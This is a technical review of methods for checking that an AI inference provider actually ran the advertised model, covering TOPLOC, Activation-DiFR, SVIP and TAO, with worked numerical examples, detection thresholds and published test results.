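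The verifier evaluates the stored polynomial before comparing, because fitting a polynomial to its own activations and comparing the coefficients would not tolerate small differences. If the value at index 20 is 2 instead of 1, the polynomial through the three points is 7 + 6x. The smallest possible change in one value has altered one coefficient and eliminated another, so the stored bytes of a TOPLOC fingerprint are almost as sensitive as those of a cryptographic hash. But at the remainders 5, 0 and 2, the new polynomial returns 3, 7 and 2, and only one of these values differs from the original, by a single step.

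In the real scheme, the verifier first counts how many of the 128 exponents differ. For the activations whose exponents agree, it then calculates the mean and median difference between the mantissas. If the provider's value is 2.703125 and the verifier's is 2.6875, the exponents agree and the mantissas, 45 and 44, differ by 1. A few large differences can raise the mean, while the median rises only if most of the values have shifted.

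Comparing only the exponents would be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. The bf16 numbers 1.9921875 and 2 are adjacent but have different exponents, while 2 and 3.984375 have the same exponent even though one is almost twice the other. The verifier therefore has to allow a certain number of exponent mismatches and also check the mantissas.

For bf16, Ong and colleagues set the limits at 38 exponent mismatches, a mean mantissa difference of 10 and a median of 8. The limit on the mean is generous, since 10 mantissa steps are 4–8% of an activation's value, depending on where the value lies between two powers of two. Two mantissas chosen at random would differ by about 43 steps on average.

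### Tests and thresholds

Ong and colleagues measured how much honest runs differ by generating answers on one setup and recomputing the hidden states on another. They varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs in tensor parallelism and the attention implementation. They never found more than 28 exponent mismatches out of 128.

Other tests covered changes that TOPLOC should detect. When the provider ran an altered prompt and the verifier used the original, at least 67 exponents differed. When the provider ran a different model, about 125 to 128 exponents differed.

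The last result is what chance would produce. If the two sets of hidden states have nothing in common, the polynomial returns practically random 16-bit numbers at the verifier's indices. Each number has a 1/256 chance of having the right 8 exponent bits, so 128 activations should produce half a match on average. Any reasonable threshold will therefore catch the replacement of a model with an unrelated one.

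Altered prompts are harder to detect. In the closest case, 61 of the 128 exponents still matched, when chance alone would produce an average of 0.5 matches. Many of the largest activations evidently depend more on the model and the text of the answer than on the exact prompt. This is a drawback of selecting activations for their stability, because an activation that barely changes with rounding may also barely change in response to a small but real difference.

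Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC classified all the runs correctly with these thresholds, but they chose the thresholds after looking at the same error statistics. Any number from 28 to 66 would have separated the honest runs from the altered prompts. The experiment shows that a gap existed in these data, but it doesn't measure how often a threshold of 38 would fail on new models, prompts or hardware. The highest count among honest runs can only rise as more runs come in, and nobody can tell from the maximum alone how quickly it will reach 38. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, 2,000 honest queries without a false alarm would only show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below about 0.15%, which still allows up to about 1,500 false alarms in a million checks.

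Tests of number formats showed that TOPLOC can detect a provider that promises fp32 and computes in bf16, but not one that promises bf16 and computes in fp32. Two fp32 runs agree very closely, so a verifier who expects fp32 can set tight limits that a bf16 run exceeds. Two bf16 runs differ from each other about as much as either differs from an fp32 run, so a verifier who expects bf16 needs looser limits, and an fp32 run passes as ordinary noise. This matters little in practice, since computing in fp32 costs the provider more and gives the customer a slightly more accurate result.

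Ong and colleagues acknowledge two more important limitations. TOPLOC may fail to distinguish bf16 from fp8, a family of 8-bit formats, and it may miss small fine-tunes, which are models trained slightly further from the original weights. In both cases, the largest activations can stay within the thresholds for honest runs. Providers have a good reason to use fp8, because values stored in it take half as much memory as in bf16. The claim of 100% accuracy therefore covers only the modifications tested, which did not include some of those most tempting to providers.

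Karvonen and colleagues go further and describe the single global threshold as unsuccessful at detecting minor deviations such as quantization. The fault seems to lie mainly in the threshold, because in their own experiments a classifier trained on TOPLOC's scores for a particular model detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens. The 258 bytes evidently contain more information than the fixed limits make use of. (Their own fingerprint, based on random projections, needed less data for the same accuracy.)

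### An outside test

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) tested TOPLOC against attacks it was not tuned for. On Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, TOPLOC detected 82.59% of the attacks. It scored close to 100% on a prompt manipulation from its own original tests, but did worse when the attacker added noise inside the model. Its results varied widely when the attacker made subtle changes to the prompt, such as swapping a name or an adjective.

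These weaknesses are plausible because swapping one adjective changes far less of the input than adding a new instruction, and the closest of the original prompt tests already left almost half of the exponents intact. Baser and colleagues attribute the misses to fixed thresholds and to TOPLOC's use of only the last layer, since changes in early layers can fade before reaching it.

The exact figure deserves less trust than the general pattern. Baser and colleagues were promoting a competing scheme, which detected 96.02% of the attacks in the same comparison. Their table also gives a detection accuracy of 0% for comparing the complete last-layer activations, a method they describe as a high-accuracy upper bound. A fingerprint that keeps 0.1% of the activations could hardly detect most attacks if the full set detected none. The 0% may be a placeholder or the result of a different decision rule,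 but either way the table's accuracy figures aren't directly comparable.

### What it costs

The last hidden states of 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B take up 262,144 bytes in bf16, about 1,000 times as much as the fingerprint. The ratio is higher for larger models, because the fingerprint stays the same size while the hidden states grow. For the 100,000 long queries to the 70-billion-weight model, the hidden states would take up 6.7 terabytes, while the fingerprints take up about 3.3 gigabytes, only twice the size of the tokens themselves.

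The provider's extra work is also small. Baser and colleagues report that producing TOPLOC fingerprints took 141 milliseconds after an inference of 10.165 seconds, or about 1.4% of the inference time. However, the provider has to modify its serving software to capture the hidden states while the model is running.

Most of the burden falls on the verifier, which needs a GPU with enough memory for the whole model and has to replay the answer. The replay is fast. Baser and colleagues list a verification time of 81 milliseconds, about 1/125 of the time the original inference took. Prime Intellect advertises verification up to 100 times faster than generation. These figures are hard to reconcile with the advantage of 3 to 5 times that Karvonen and colleagues cite for prefill over decode, unless the baselines differ.

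For a single answer, decode is so inefficient that one prefill pass over the finished text can easily be 100 times faster. A busy provider generates many answers at once and moves the weights only once per step for all of them, so it uses much less GPU time per token and the verifier saves less by comparison. The high speedup figures are therefore probably realistic for how quickly a verifier can check a single answer, but they overstate how much computing power it saves compared with an efficient provider.

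### Checking untrusted workers

Prime Intellect first used TOPLOC on a large scale in training INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company started from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, and improved it with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts many mathematics and programming problems, a program marks the answers, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training. The company trained the model on its own cluster, while outside workers generated the answers. Anyone with suitable GPUs could join them.

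A dishonest worker could save effort by running a smaller or compressed model, whose answers would contaminate the training data. Fingerprinting suits this arrangement well because Prime Intellect has the weights of the model it is training and controls the software that the workers run. It therefore avoids both obstacles that an ordinary customer of a commercial service faces.

The workers ran the model in bf16 on vLLM, with a small addition that captured the last hidden states. QwQ-32B has 5,120 activations per hidden state, so keeping all of them until the end of a 32,000-token answer would have taken about 330 megabytes of memory. The software instead computed a fingerprint after every 32 tokens and discarded the hidden states. It did this on the CPU while the GPU kept generating, so generation slowed by only about 1%.

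Each worker uploaded its answers and fingerprints in files. Trusted validators replayed a random selection with prefill and compared the resulting hidden states with the fingerprints. If a file failed, the validators rejected it, and the worker lost its stake (a penalty known as slashing) and its place in the pool.

Random checks are enough to deter cheating because a worker can't know in advance which files the validators will choose. Suppose they check 5% of the files and recognise every dishonest one they check. A worker that always cheats has about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of submitting 60 files without being caught. A worker that cheats only occasionally is less likely to be caught but also saves less. The penalty must be large compared with the saving, and the deterrent is weaker if TOPLOC misses a particular kind of cheating altogether.

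Checking the answers did not delay training. In the run with shorter answers, sending new weights to all workers took 14 minutes on average, and the first file of answers arrived about 10 minutes later. The validators typically finished their checks within a minute. Enough verified answers for the next training step were ready 22 minutes after the weights had gone out, about as long as a training step took.

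Prime Intellect combined TOPLOC with other checks. It used a SHA-256 hash for the weights, so that an honest worker could detect a faulty download before generating anything. An exact hash works here because copying a file involves no rounding. The validators also reproduced the random choice of problems, to make sure workers weren't picking easy ones, and rejected answers that broke off too early. They tested the choice of tokens separately, because TOPLOC checks only the computation up to the last hidden state.

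Jaghouar and colleagues write that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models, which is a stronger claim than the original tests support, given the admitted difficulty with fp8. TOPLOC's weakness on small fine-tunes also matters here, because the weights changed only by a few small updates at each training step. Workers had to download 62 gigabytes of new weights after every step, and one with a slow connection could have skipped a download and continued with the old weights. TOPLOC might well have missed the difference. The damage would probably have been slight, since Jaghouar and colleagues found in a test on a smaller model that training worked just as well with answers from weights up to four steps old.

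A second project, in June and July 2025, used a new version of the method. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) announced a dataset of worked solutions, many of them from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model too large for most individual machines. Several workers therefore ran the model together by pipeline parallelism, each computing some of the layers, so any of them could have caused a wrong result.

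TOPLOC v2 first checks the pipeline's last hidden states, which depend on every stage. If they match, the validator accepts the whole group. If they don't, it replays the stages in order, finds the first one whose output is wrong and penalises that worker. The new version also checks how tokens were sampled, which Prime Intellect acknowledges the original could not verify.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports on a project that produced four million samples on 1,253 GPUs, ranging from consumer cards such as the RTX 4090 to the H200. The false positive rate was 0.000925%, or 37 penalties. Checking took 25 times less compute than repeating the original work, taking the median for each model and averaging over the models. This is well below the advertised maximum reduction of 100 times and is probably a better guide to the compute needed in regular use.

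The low number of false alarms is the best evidence so far that TOPLOC tolerates differences between GPUs outside the laboratory. The hardware was much more varied than in the original tests, and DeepSeek-R1 is more sensitive to rounding errors because it is a mixture-of-experts model. But the true rate may be higher than reported, because the calculation divides penalties by samples. The validators may not have checked every sample, and one penalty could apply to a file with many samples. Prime Intellect also doesn't explain how it established that the 37 penalised workers were honest. Nor does it report how many dishonest workers it caught, which matters because a check with very loose thresholds would also produce few false alarms.

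## Fingerprints from random and learned projections

TOPLOC keeps only 128 of the 131,072 activations in 32 hidden states, so it can miss a change spread thinly over the rest. Karvonen and colleagues designed a fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, that condenses each token's hidden state into a few numbers, for example eight, each a random weighted sum of all the activations in that state.

### One token's fingerprint

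The provider and the verifier share a seed, the starting value for a random number generator. Both use it to generate the same matrix P, which has k rows and D columns. D is the number of activations in a hidden state (4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B), and k is much smaller. The rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, which makes P a random orthogonal projection.

Let a be the hidden state that the provider computes for a token, and b the one that the verifier gets for the same token in a replay. The provider sends the k numbers f = P a. The verifier computes g = P b and takes the Euclidean distance between the two lists:

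d = √((f(1) − g(1))² + … + (f(k) − g(k))²)

A toy case with four activations and two rows shows the procedure. Take the rows (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½), which are not random but do have length 1 and are perpendicular. If the provider's hidden state is (6, 2, −3, 1), its fingerprint is

f(1) = (6 + 2 − 3 + 1) / 2 = 3

f(2) = (6 − 2 − 3 − 1) / 2 = 0

Now suppose the verifier gets 6.2 instead of 6 for the first activation. Its fingerprint is then (3.1, 0.1), which is 0.14 away from the provider's. This one change affects both numbers in the fingerprint, and half the change would give half the distance. TOPLOC lacks this proportionality, as the slipped-index example showed.

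Any projection to fewer dimensions, such as from four activations to two numbers, misses some differences entirely. If the verifier's third activation were also −3.2 instead of −3, the two changes would cancel in both sums and the fingerprints would be identical. Choosing the rows at random makes it extremely unlikely that the projection entirely misses an actual difference.

With k = 8, the projection adds only 32,768 multiplications per token to the roughly 8 billion the model itself takes. As with TOPLOC, the provider has to modify its serving software, but it doesn't have to reveal its token-sampling seed. Token-DiFR, the companion method that checks the output tokens, needs that seed at temperatures above zero.

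### How much of a difference survives

A projection is linear, so f − g = P(a − b). The distance between the fingerprints therefore depends only on the difference v = a − b and not on the hidden states themselves. Its square is a sum with one term for each row r of the matrix:

|P v|² = (r(1) · v)² + (r(2) · v)² + … + (r(k) · v)²

If P had all D rows, it would only rotate v, and by Pythagoras' theorem the D squares would add up to |v|². Since the rows point in random directions, no row has a larger expected share than any other, so each square is |v|²/D on average. The k rows that the fingerprint uses therefore give

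expected |P v|² = (k/D) × |v|²

For D = 4,096 and k = 8, squared distances shrink by a factor of 512 on average, and typical distances by its square root, about 22.6. For illustration, suppose that numerical noise moves a hidden state by a distance of 1 and that 4-bit weights move it by 4. The fingerprints will then typically be about 0.044 apart in the honest case and 0.18 apart in the quantized one, so the ratio between the two is still four.

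A single token can deviate from these averages, because its difference may lie closer to or further from the chosen rows. When k is much smaller than D, the relative standard deviation of the squared distance is about √(2/k), or 50% for k = 8. In the example, a verifier who accepts false alarms on 1% of honest tokens would set the limit at a distance of 0.070. About 0.4% of the quantized tokens would fall below it and go undetected. If quantization moved the hidden state by 2 instead of 4, about a quarter would go undetected.

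Averaging over four tokens cuts the scatter of the mean squared distance from 50% to 25%. With the limit reset to keep the same false alarm rate, fewer than 0.2% of four-token groups would go undetected in the harder case. This calculation assumes that the original distance is the same for every token and that the differences at separate tokens point in unrelated directions. Real differences vary in size and may share a common direction. If they do, a matrix that happens to understate one of them also understates the others, and averaging helps less.

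Karvonen and colleagues justify the compression with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. According to this 1984 result, a set of vectors can be mapped into far fewer dimensions with all the distances between them nearly unchanged, apart from a common scale factor. A random projection achieves this with high probability. The number of dimensions required depends on the number of vectors and the acceptable error, but not on D.

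The lemma explains the idea but doesn't guarantee the result at the fingerprint lengths used here. One standard version requires about 330 dimensions to keep every squared distance among 1,000 vectors within 50% of its scaled value. A verifier can use eight or fewer because it compares only one pair of vectors per token, and because an occasional poor estimate has little effect on an average.

### Detecting quantization

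Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model in which rounding errors often change the choice of experts. They ran each model in nine configurations, generating up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. The reference configuration was vLLM in bf16 on an H200. Four others were also correct but numerically noisier: one A100, four A100s in tensor parallelism, four H200s in tensor parallelism, and one H200 running the Hugging Face library instead of vLLM. The remaining four each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an FP8 KV cache, a wrong sampling temperature or a wrong sampling seed.

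Activation-DiFR can detect only the first two of these faults. The verifier replays the tokens that the provider chose, so a wrong temperature or seed doesn't change the hidden states it compares.

The verifier replayed all the texts in the reference configuration. Karvonen and colleagues then drew random batches of tokens from each configuration, averaged the distances in each batch, and trained a simple classifier to separate honest batches from faulty ones. They measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a random faulty batch scores higher than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also calculated AUC at 1% FPR, which considers only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches and is also 0.5 at chance. This measure is closer to what a verifier needs, because nobody would use a test that wrongly flags a tenth of honest providers.

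Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest of the three models:

| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights: AUC | 4-bit weights: AUC at 1% FPR | FP8 KV cache: AUC | FP8 KV cache: AUC at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9911 | 0.6658 | 0.9206 | 0.5115 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.9854 | 0.9507 | 0.5706 |
| 4 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9836 | 0.6999 |
| 8 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9982 | 0.9294 |
| 16 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9984 |

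The best-known result, an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights from 2 tokens, uses the more lenient measure. At 1% FPR, the score for 2 tokens is 0.985, meaning the classifier caught about 97% of the faulty batches on average over the permitted thresholds. With 4 tokens, the separation was nearly perfect on both measures. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version still mentions detection from 2 tokens but no longer gives an AUC for it.

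The results for the wrong sampling seed show why the stricter measure matters. The fingerprint contains no information about the seed, yet the AUC was about 0.85. At 1% FPR it was 0.51, which is practically chance. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such effects to the honest baseline mixing several hardware setups, while each faulty configuration runs on only one. A classifier can then partly recognise the hardware instead of the fault.

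Quantizing the KV cache to FP8 is harder to detect, probably because it leaves the weights intact and only makes the stored keys and values coarser. Qwen3-30B-A3B needed 16 to 20 tokens for reliable detection, while Llama 3.1 8B needed about 4 with k = 8. Even 20 tokens is very few by comparison with Token-DiFR, which took several thousand to detect the same fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B. (For that model, the main results exclude the Hugging Face runs from the honest baseline, because their output deviated about as much as that of an FP8 cache.)

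These token counts apply to random samples from many answers. Neighbouring tokens in one answer share a context and a KV cache, so their errors are probably related, and two tokens from the same sentence may provide less evidence than two from separate conversations. This matters little for detecting 4-bit weights, because an answer usually has hundreds of tokens, but it matters more for a verifier looking for a slight fault in a single short answer.

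### Bytes per token

A provider can save space by using fewer numbers per token or by fingerprinting only some of the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tried both, with 1 to 64 numbers per token and 1 to 32 fingerprinted tokens in every window of 32. They did the same for TOPLOC. For each method, they looked for the setting that detected an FP8 KV cache at a given accuracy with the fewest bytes per token. The verifier always used an H200. Each pair in the table gives the bytes per token for Activation-DiFR, then for TOPLOC.

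| AUC at 1% FPR | Llama 3.1 8B served on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B served on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B served on A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.125 / 0.219 | 0.156 / 0.312 | 1.438 / 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 / 0.406 | 0.219 / 0.438 | 2 / 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.312 / 0.625 | 0.281 / 0.562 | 7.25 / 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 30 / 54 |

When both parties used an H200, Activation-DiFR needed roughly half as much data as TOPLOC. At the highest accuracy level, Activation-DiFR used 12 bytes for 32 tokens and TOPLOC used 24, both far less than the 258 bytes TOPLOC's standard format uses, according to Ong and colleagues.

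Detection required many more bytes per token when Qwen3-30B-A3B was served on an A100. For an AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR required 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC 32, about four times its standard length. The only tested setting that uses 7.25 bytes per token takes eight numbers for each of 29 tokens in a window of 32, so the provider has to fingerprint nearly every token. Raising the AUC from 0.99 to 0.9999 increased the bytes Activation-DiFR required from 2 to 30.

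The saving in this case was 86% at an AUC of 0.99 and 77% at 0.999, both above the 25–75% range given in the abstract. But a verifier gains far more by finding out which GPU the provider uses, and getting one, than by only adopting a better fingerprint. At the highest accuracy level, changing from TOPLOC to Activation-DiFR reduced the bytes needed on the A100 from 54 to 30, while a provider on the same type of GPU as the verifier needed only 0.375.

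The byte counts in the table are somewhat idealised, because they include only one byte for each number in a fingerprint. TOPLOC's real format uses two bytes per activation, and a projected number stored in bf16 would also take two. Counting two bytes per number would double the totals for both methods and leave the ratios unchanged.

### Why a mixture beats a list of the largest activations

TOPLOC probably needed more bytes because its fingerprints retain less of the relevant information. Its original fixed thresholds can't be the reason, because it had the same help in this comparison, including a trained classifier and a free choice of length.

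Quantizing the weights changes almost every activation, usually only slightly. TOPLOC uses only the largest activations, so small changes in the others don't affect its result. A random projection uses every activation, so all the changes contribute to the distance between fingerprints.

Sending a few activations from random positions would also avoid TOPLOC's bias toward large values, and on average it would preserve squared distances just as well as a projection. But the result depends too much on which positions are chosen. If two hidden states differ in only one activation, a sample of 8 positions out of 4,096 misses the difference in 511 cases out of 512 and shows all of it in the remaining case. A projection to eight numbers shows about 1/512 of the squared difference, give or take half of that, wherever the difference is.

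The original thresholds also discard information. Suppose honest runs of some model average 10 exponent mismatches per window and one provider averages 25. Every window from that provider may stay within the limit of 38, even though a hundred of them together would clearly show a difference. A verifier can use this evidence by averaging the actual scores, as the trained classifier does.

Euclidean distance also has a potential weakness, because it gives an error of 0.5 the same weight in a huge activation as in a small one. Adjacent bf16 numbers are 0.5 apart near 100, but only 0.004 apart between ½ and 1. If one activation is near 100 and the other 4,095 are between ½ and 1, a one-step difference in the large one adds more to the distance than one-step differences in all the others combined. Noise in a few outliers could therefore hide a slight change everywhere else. Rescaling the activations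 before projecting them might help, but Activation-DiFR as defined doesn't do this.

### A trained network in place of a replay

*SVIP*, an earlier scheme by Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), also compresses hidden states into a short vector, but with a trained neural network instead of a random matrix. They designed it for marketplaces where individuals and small companies rent out spare GPUs. Customers usually lack the hardware to run a large model, so they can't replay the computation, but SVIP lets them check a provider without a copy of the weights.

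The text of an answer wouldn't be enough to identify the model. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers to 90,000 prompts to distinguish Llama 2 13B from six smaller models. On new prompts, it rejected 36.1% of the genuine answers and accepted 58.9% of the smaller models' answers, which is barely better than chance.

A classifier that recognises a model by its hidden states would be more accurate but easy to deceive. The provider could run the correct model once, store some of its hidden states, and send these with every later answer from a cheaper model. SVIP therefore requires hidden states that fit the customer's particular prompt. It works in four steps:

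1. The provider runs the prompt through the model and takes the last hidden states.
2. A network that the marketplace has trained condenses them into a vector of, for example, 1,024 numbers (about 4 kilobytes), which the provider sends with the answer.
3. The customer feeds this vector to a second, small network, which predicts a label.
4. The customer computes the correct label directly from the prompt and compares the two.

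The label can be a list of which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the prompt. With a vocabulary of a, b, c and d, the prompt "abcc" has the label (1, 1, 1, 0). The marketplace trains both networks together on hidden states from the advertised model only, so they should predict the label correctly from that model's hidden states and fail on another model's. Slight changes in the hidden states from numerical noise should rarely change the predicted label.

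A dishonest provider who knows how the labels work can defeat this simple version without running any language model. The provider computes the correct label from the prompt, then searches for a vector that makes the small network predict it. In tests by Sun and colleagues, this attack succeeded 99.90% of the time. The full protocol therefore ties the correct label to a secret that the marketplace issues, so the provider can't work out the label from the prompt alone. Activation-DiFR doesn't need such a secret because its verifier compares the fingerprint with the hidden state itself, which a provider has no obvious way to obtain without running the correct model.

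With the secret in place, Sun and colleagues tested five models with 13 to 70 billion weights against six smaller substitutes. SVIP wrongly rejected the correct model on 3.49% of prompts on average and accepted a substitute on fewer than 3%. (They call a wrong rejection a false negative, but it is called a false positive in research on Activation-DiFR.) Each check took less than a hundredth of a second. They estimate that the marketplace can securely process 80 to 120 million prompts before it must retrain the networks.

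An error rate of 3.49% is far too high to judge a provider by one prompt, so SVIP combines the results of many. If both error rates are below 5%, 30 prompts reduce the risk of a wrong verdict in either direction to less than 1 in 100,000. This assumes that the errors are independent, but an honest provider with unusual hardware might fail more often on all its prompts. A dishonest provider might also substitute the model only part of the time. If it did so for a fifth of the prompts, it would still pass about 78% of the checks. The marketplace would have to set the pass mark above 78%, much closer to the honest rate of 96.5%, and would then need considerably more than 30 prompts.

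SVIP also verifies less than a replay does. Its hidden states come from the prompt, so a match indicates that the correct model processed the prompt but doesn't directly verify the tokens of the answer. The tests substituted different, smaller models, not compressed copies of the same model. A network that has learned to ignore small numerical changes may well also ignore those caused by mild quantization.

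The customer also has to trust the marketplace, which trains the networks and manages the secrets. Sun and colleagues consider such a third party necessary and compare it to the certificate authorities that vouch for websites' identities. The marketplace has a commercial interest in catching cheats, but it also earns money from the providers it is supposed to check.

TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR, both from 2025, avoid the trained networks and the trusted trainer by having the verifier replay the answer. They are more sensitive to small changes and cover every token that the provider fingerprints. But they haven't clearly replaced SVIP, since Karvonen and colleagues compared their method only with TOPLOC, and a customer without a large GPU still can't replay the answer. Such a customer would have to pay someone else to do it and trust them instead of the marketplace.

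## How much difference to accept

A verifier comparing fingerprints must decide whether rounding alone can explain the difference between them. Karvonen and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the provider followed the agreed specification, which covers the weights, the number format and the sampling settings, so any difference is numerical noise. The alternative is that the provider deviated from the specification. The verifier computes a score S from the differences and flags the provider if S exceeds a threshold τ.

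The test can flag an honest provider (a false alarm) or clear a faulty one (a miss). Raising the threshold τ causes fewer false alarms but more misses. To estimate the false alarm rate, the verifier runs the specified model on trusted hardware and collects the scores as a baseline. If τ is the 99th percentile of the baseline, about 1% of honest runs will exceed it. The miss rate depends on the fault, so the verifier has to produce faulty runs deliberately to measure it.

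*One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models by their one-token answers to a set of prompts, uses a measure from biometrics called the equal error rate. It compares a model's answers with more answers from the same model (genuine trials) and with answers from other models (impostor trials), then finds the point where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate. This is convenient for comparing methods, but a verifier in regular use needs a lower false alarm rate, because most answers are probably honest. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 answers come from a faulty model. If both error rates are 5%, the verifier raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Even a 1% false alarm rate produces 99 false alarms, so a single alarm is only a reason to check more answers.

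### Averaging many tokens

One token rarely provides enough evidence, so the verifier averages the scores of many. Suppose the scores of honest tokens have a standard deviation of σ and a fault raises the mean score by Δ. If the tokens are independent, the average of n scores has a standard deviation of only σ/√n, while the shift remains Δ. To keep both false alarms and misses at 1%, the verifier needs about

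n = (4.65 × σ/Δ)²

tokens, assuming roughly bell-shaped averages. A shift of half a standard deviation takes about 87 tokens, and a shift of a tenth takes about 2,200. Halving the shift quadruples the number of tokens.

Checks of whole answers add up in a similar way. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that never flags an honest answer but catches only 1% of dishonest ones. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, one random check has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, and about 3,000 checks have a 95% chance. This works only if false alarms are practically impossible. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, an audit of 3,000 answers would flag an honest provider 26% of the time if a single alarm counted as proof of cheating.

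### Clipping extreme scores

A few extreme scores can dominate an average. Clipping prevents this by replacing every score above a limit with the limit, which is usually a high percentile of the honest baseline.

Karvonen and colleagues' figures for Token-DiFR, their method for checking output tokens, show how outliers can distort an average. A token's score is zero if the provider and verifier choose the same token with the same random seed. Otherwise, the score measures how far the provider's token falls short of the verifier's choice. For Qwen3-8B on an H200, one honest token in 1,000 scores above 0.21, and one in 100,000 scores above 4.28. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, a single score of 4.28 raises the average by 0.0043. An FP8 KV cache gives an average of only about 0.01, so two or three such outliers could make an honest batch look faulty. Clipping scores at 0.21 reduces the amount each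 outlier adds to the average to 0.0002.

Clipping at this level does little to hide quantization, because quantization affects many tokens. With 4-bit weights, one token in 100 scores above 1.36. Clipping cuts these scores to 0.21, but the quantized batch still has at least ten times as many tokens at the limit as an honest batch.

A rare bug has the opposite pattern. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampler that, for 1% of tokens, picks at random between the two most likely candidates. It often picks the right one anyway, so the 99th percentile of the scores is only 0.01, but the 99.9th is 2.37. Nearly all the evidence is in a few large scores, and clipping at 0.21 would remove most of it.

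Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend clipping at the 99.9th percentile for quantization and at the 99.999th for rare bugs. A good choice of percentile could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. For the same bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary averaging failed, but when the researchers set all scores below the 99.99th percentile to zero, 10,000 tokens were enough for perfect separation.

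A sampling bug doesn't alter the hidden states, but the same reasoning applies to fingerprints when a fault, such as a kernel failing at certain batch sizes, affects only a few tokens. A verifier who doesn't know what fault to expect can calculate several averages, each with a different clipping level. Testing each average adds false alarms, so five tests that each have a 1% false alarm rate can flag up to 5% of honest batches.

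### Calculating the worst case

A verifier can also set a tolerance without measuring honest runs, by calculating the largest error that rounding could cause. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2^−24 in fp32. A dot product of length n multiplies n pairs of numbers and adds the products. Each product passes through at most n roundings, one when the GPU computes it and up to n − 1 during the additions. In the worst case, every rounding error is as large as possible and they all push the result in the same direction. The total error is then at most

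n·u / (1 − n·u) × (|a(1)·b(1)| + … + |a(n)·b(n)|)

This bound holds for any order of additions, so it covers every kernel and chip that follows the standard rounding rules. For n = 4,096 in fp32, the factor in front of the sum is about 0.00024.

The bound is valid only if n·u is below 1. In bf16, u is 2^−8, so n·u is 16 for a dot product of 4,096 terms, and the formula gives a negative number. A dot product in pure bf16 has no useful bound of this kind once it reaches 256 terms. The usual procedure adds bf16 products in fp32, and its bound is roughly the fp32 bound plus 0.4% of the result for the final rounding to bf16. The bound is somewhat larger on tensor cores that cut off low bits.

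Even a valid bound is very loose. Suppose the 4,096 products have sizes around 1 and random signs. Their absolute values add up to about 4,096, so the bound allows an error of 1. The sum is typically about 64 or −64, and if the rounding errors are independent, the actual error is around 0.0001, about 10,000 times smaller than the bound.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) also uses a probabilistic bound. It assumes that rounding errors are independent and average zero, so they partly cancel, and it replaces n·u with about 4√n·u. For n = 4,096, this is 16 times tighter. The bound holds for each number with a probability of at least 99.93%, so an average of up to almost three activations in a hidden state of 4,096 could exceed it. Real errors usually stay well below either bound, but the probabilistic one no longer guarantees that an honest provider will pass a test that checks every activation.

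*Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) sets tolerances for GPU kernels at the 95th percentile of the errors measured in correct runs. These were typically about 200 times tighter than tolerances picked by hand. They raised the number of faulty runs detected from 1,805 to 2,034 out of 2,467, but they also caused 20 false alarms in 1,882 correct runs, where the hand-picked tolerances had caused none.

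### TAO: a tolerance for every operator

Yao and colleagues combine calculated and measured tolerances in TAO, a protocol for checking models that the verifier can rerun. TAO has separate limits for each operator, a single step such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. The tested models have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators.

To calibrate the limits, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU: an RTX 4090, an RTX 6000, an A100 and an H100. For every operator and every pair of GPUs, they calculated the absolute and relative differences between the numbers in the outputs. They recorded the percentiles of these differences, from the 1st to the 100th, kept the largest value of each percentile across all pairs and inputs, and tripled it as a safety margin. An output passes only if it stays within the limit at every percentile, so a provider can't pass by keeping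 the largest error small while spreading moderate errors over half the numbers.

The four models, all run in fp32, were Qwen3-8B, the older language model BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5. For Qwen3-8B, the measured differences were mostly between 10^−6 and 10^−5, and the calculated bounds between 10^−3 and 10^−2. Yao and colleagues describe the measured thresholds as 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones, but this applies only to transformers. For ResNet-152, the measured differences and calculated bounds were both around 10^−5.

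The measured thresholds caused no false alarms in tests with 1,000 honest inputs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). TOPLOC's original tests also produced no false alarms, and they don't rule out a low rate either.

Yao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest provider that knows all the limits. It adds a small error to each operator's output, using gradients to find the errors within the tolerance that push the model most strongly toward a chosen wrong answer. For Qwen3-8B, the wrong answer was a different next token. They attacked three of the four models, leaving out Stable Diffusion, and sorted the targets into five groups by how close they were to the model's original answer. The table gives the highest success rate in any group.

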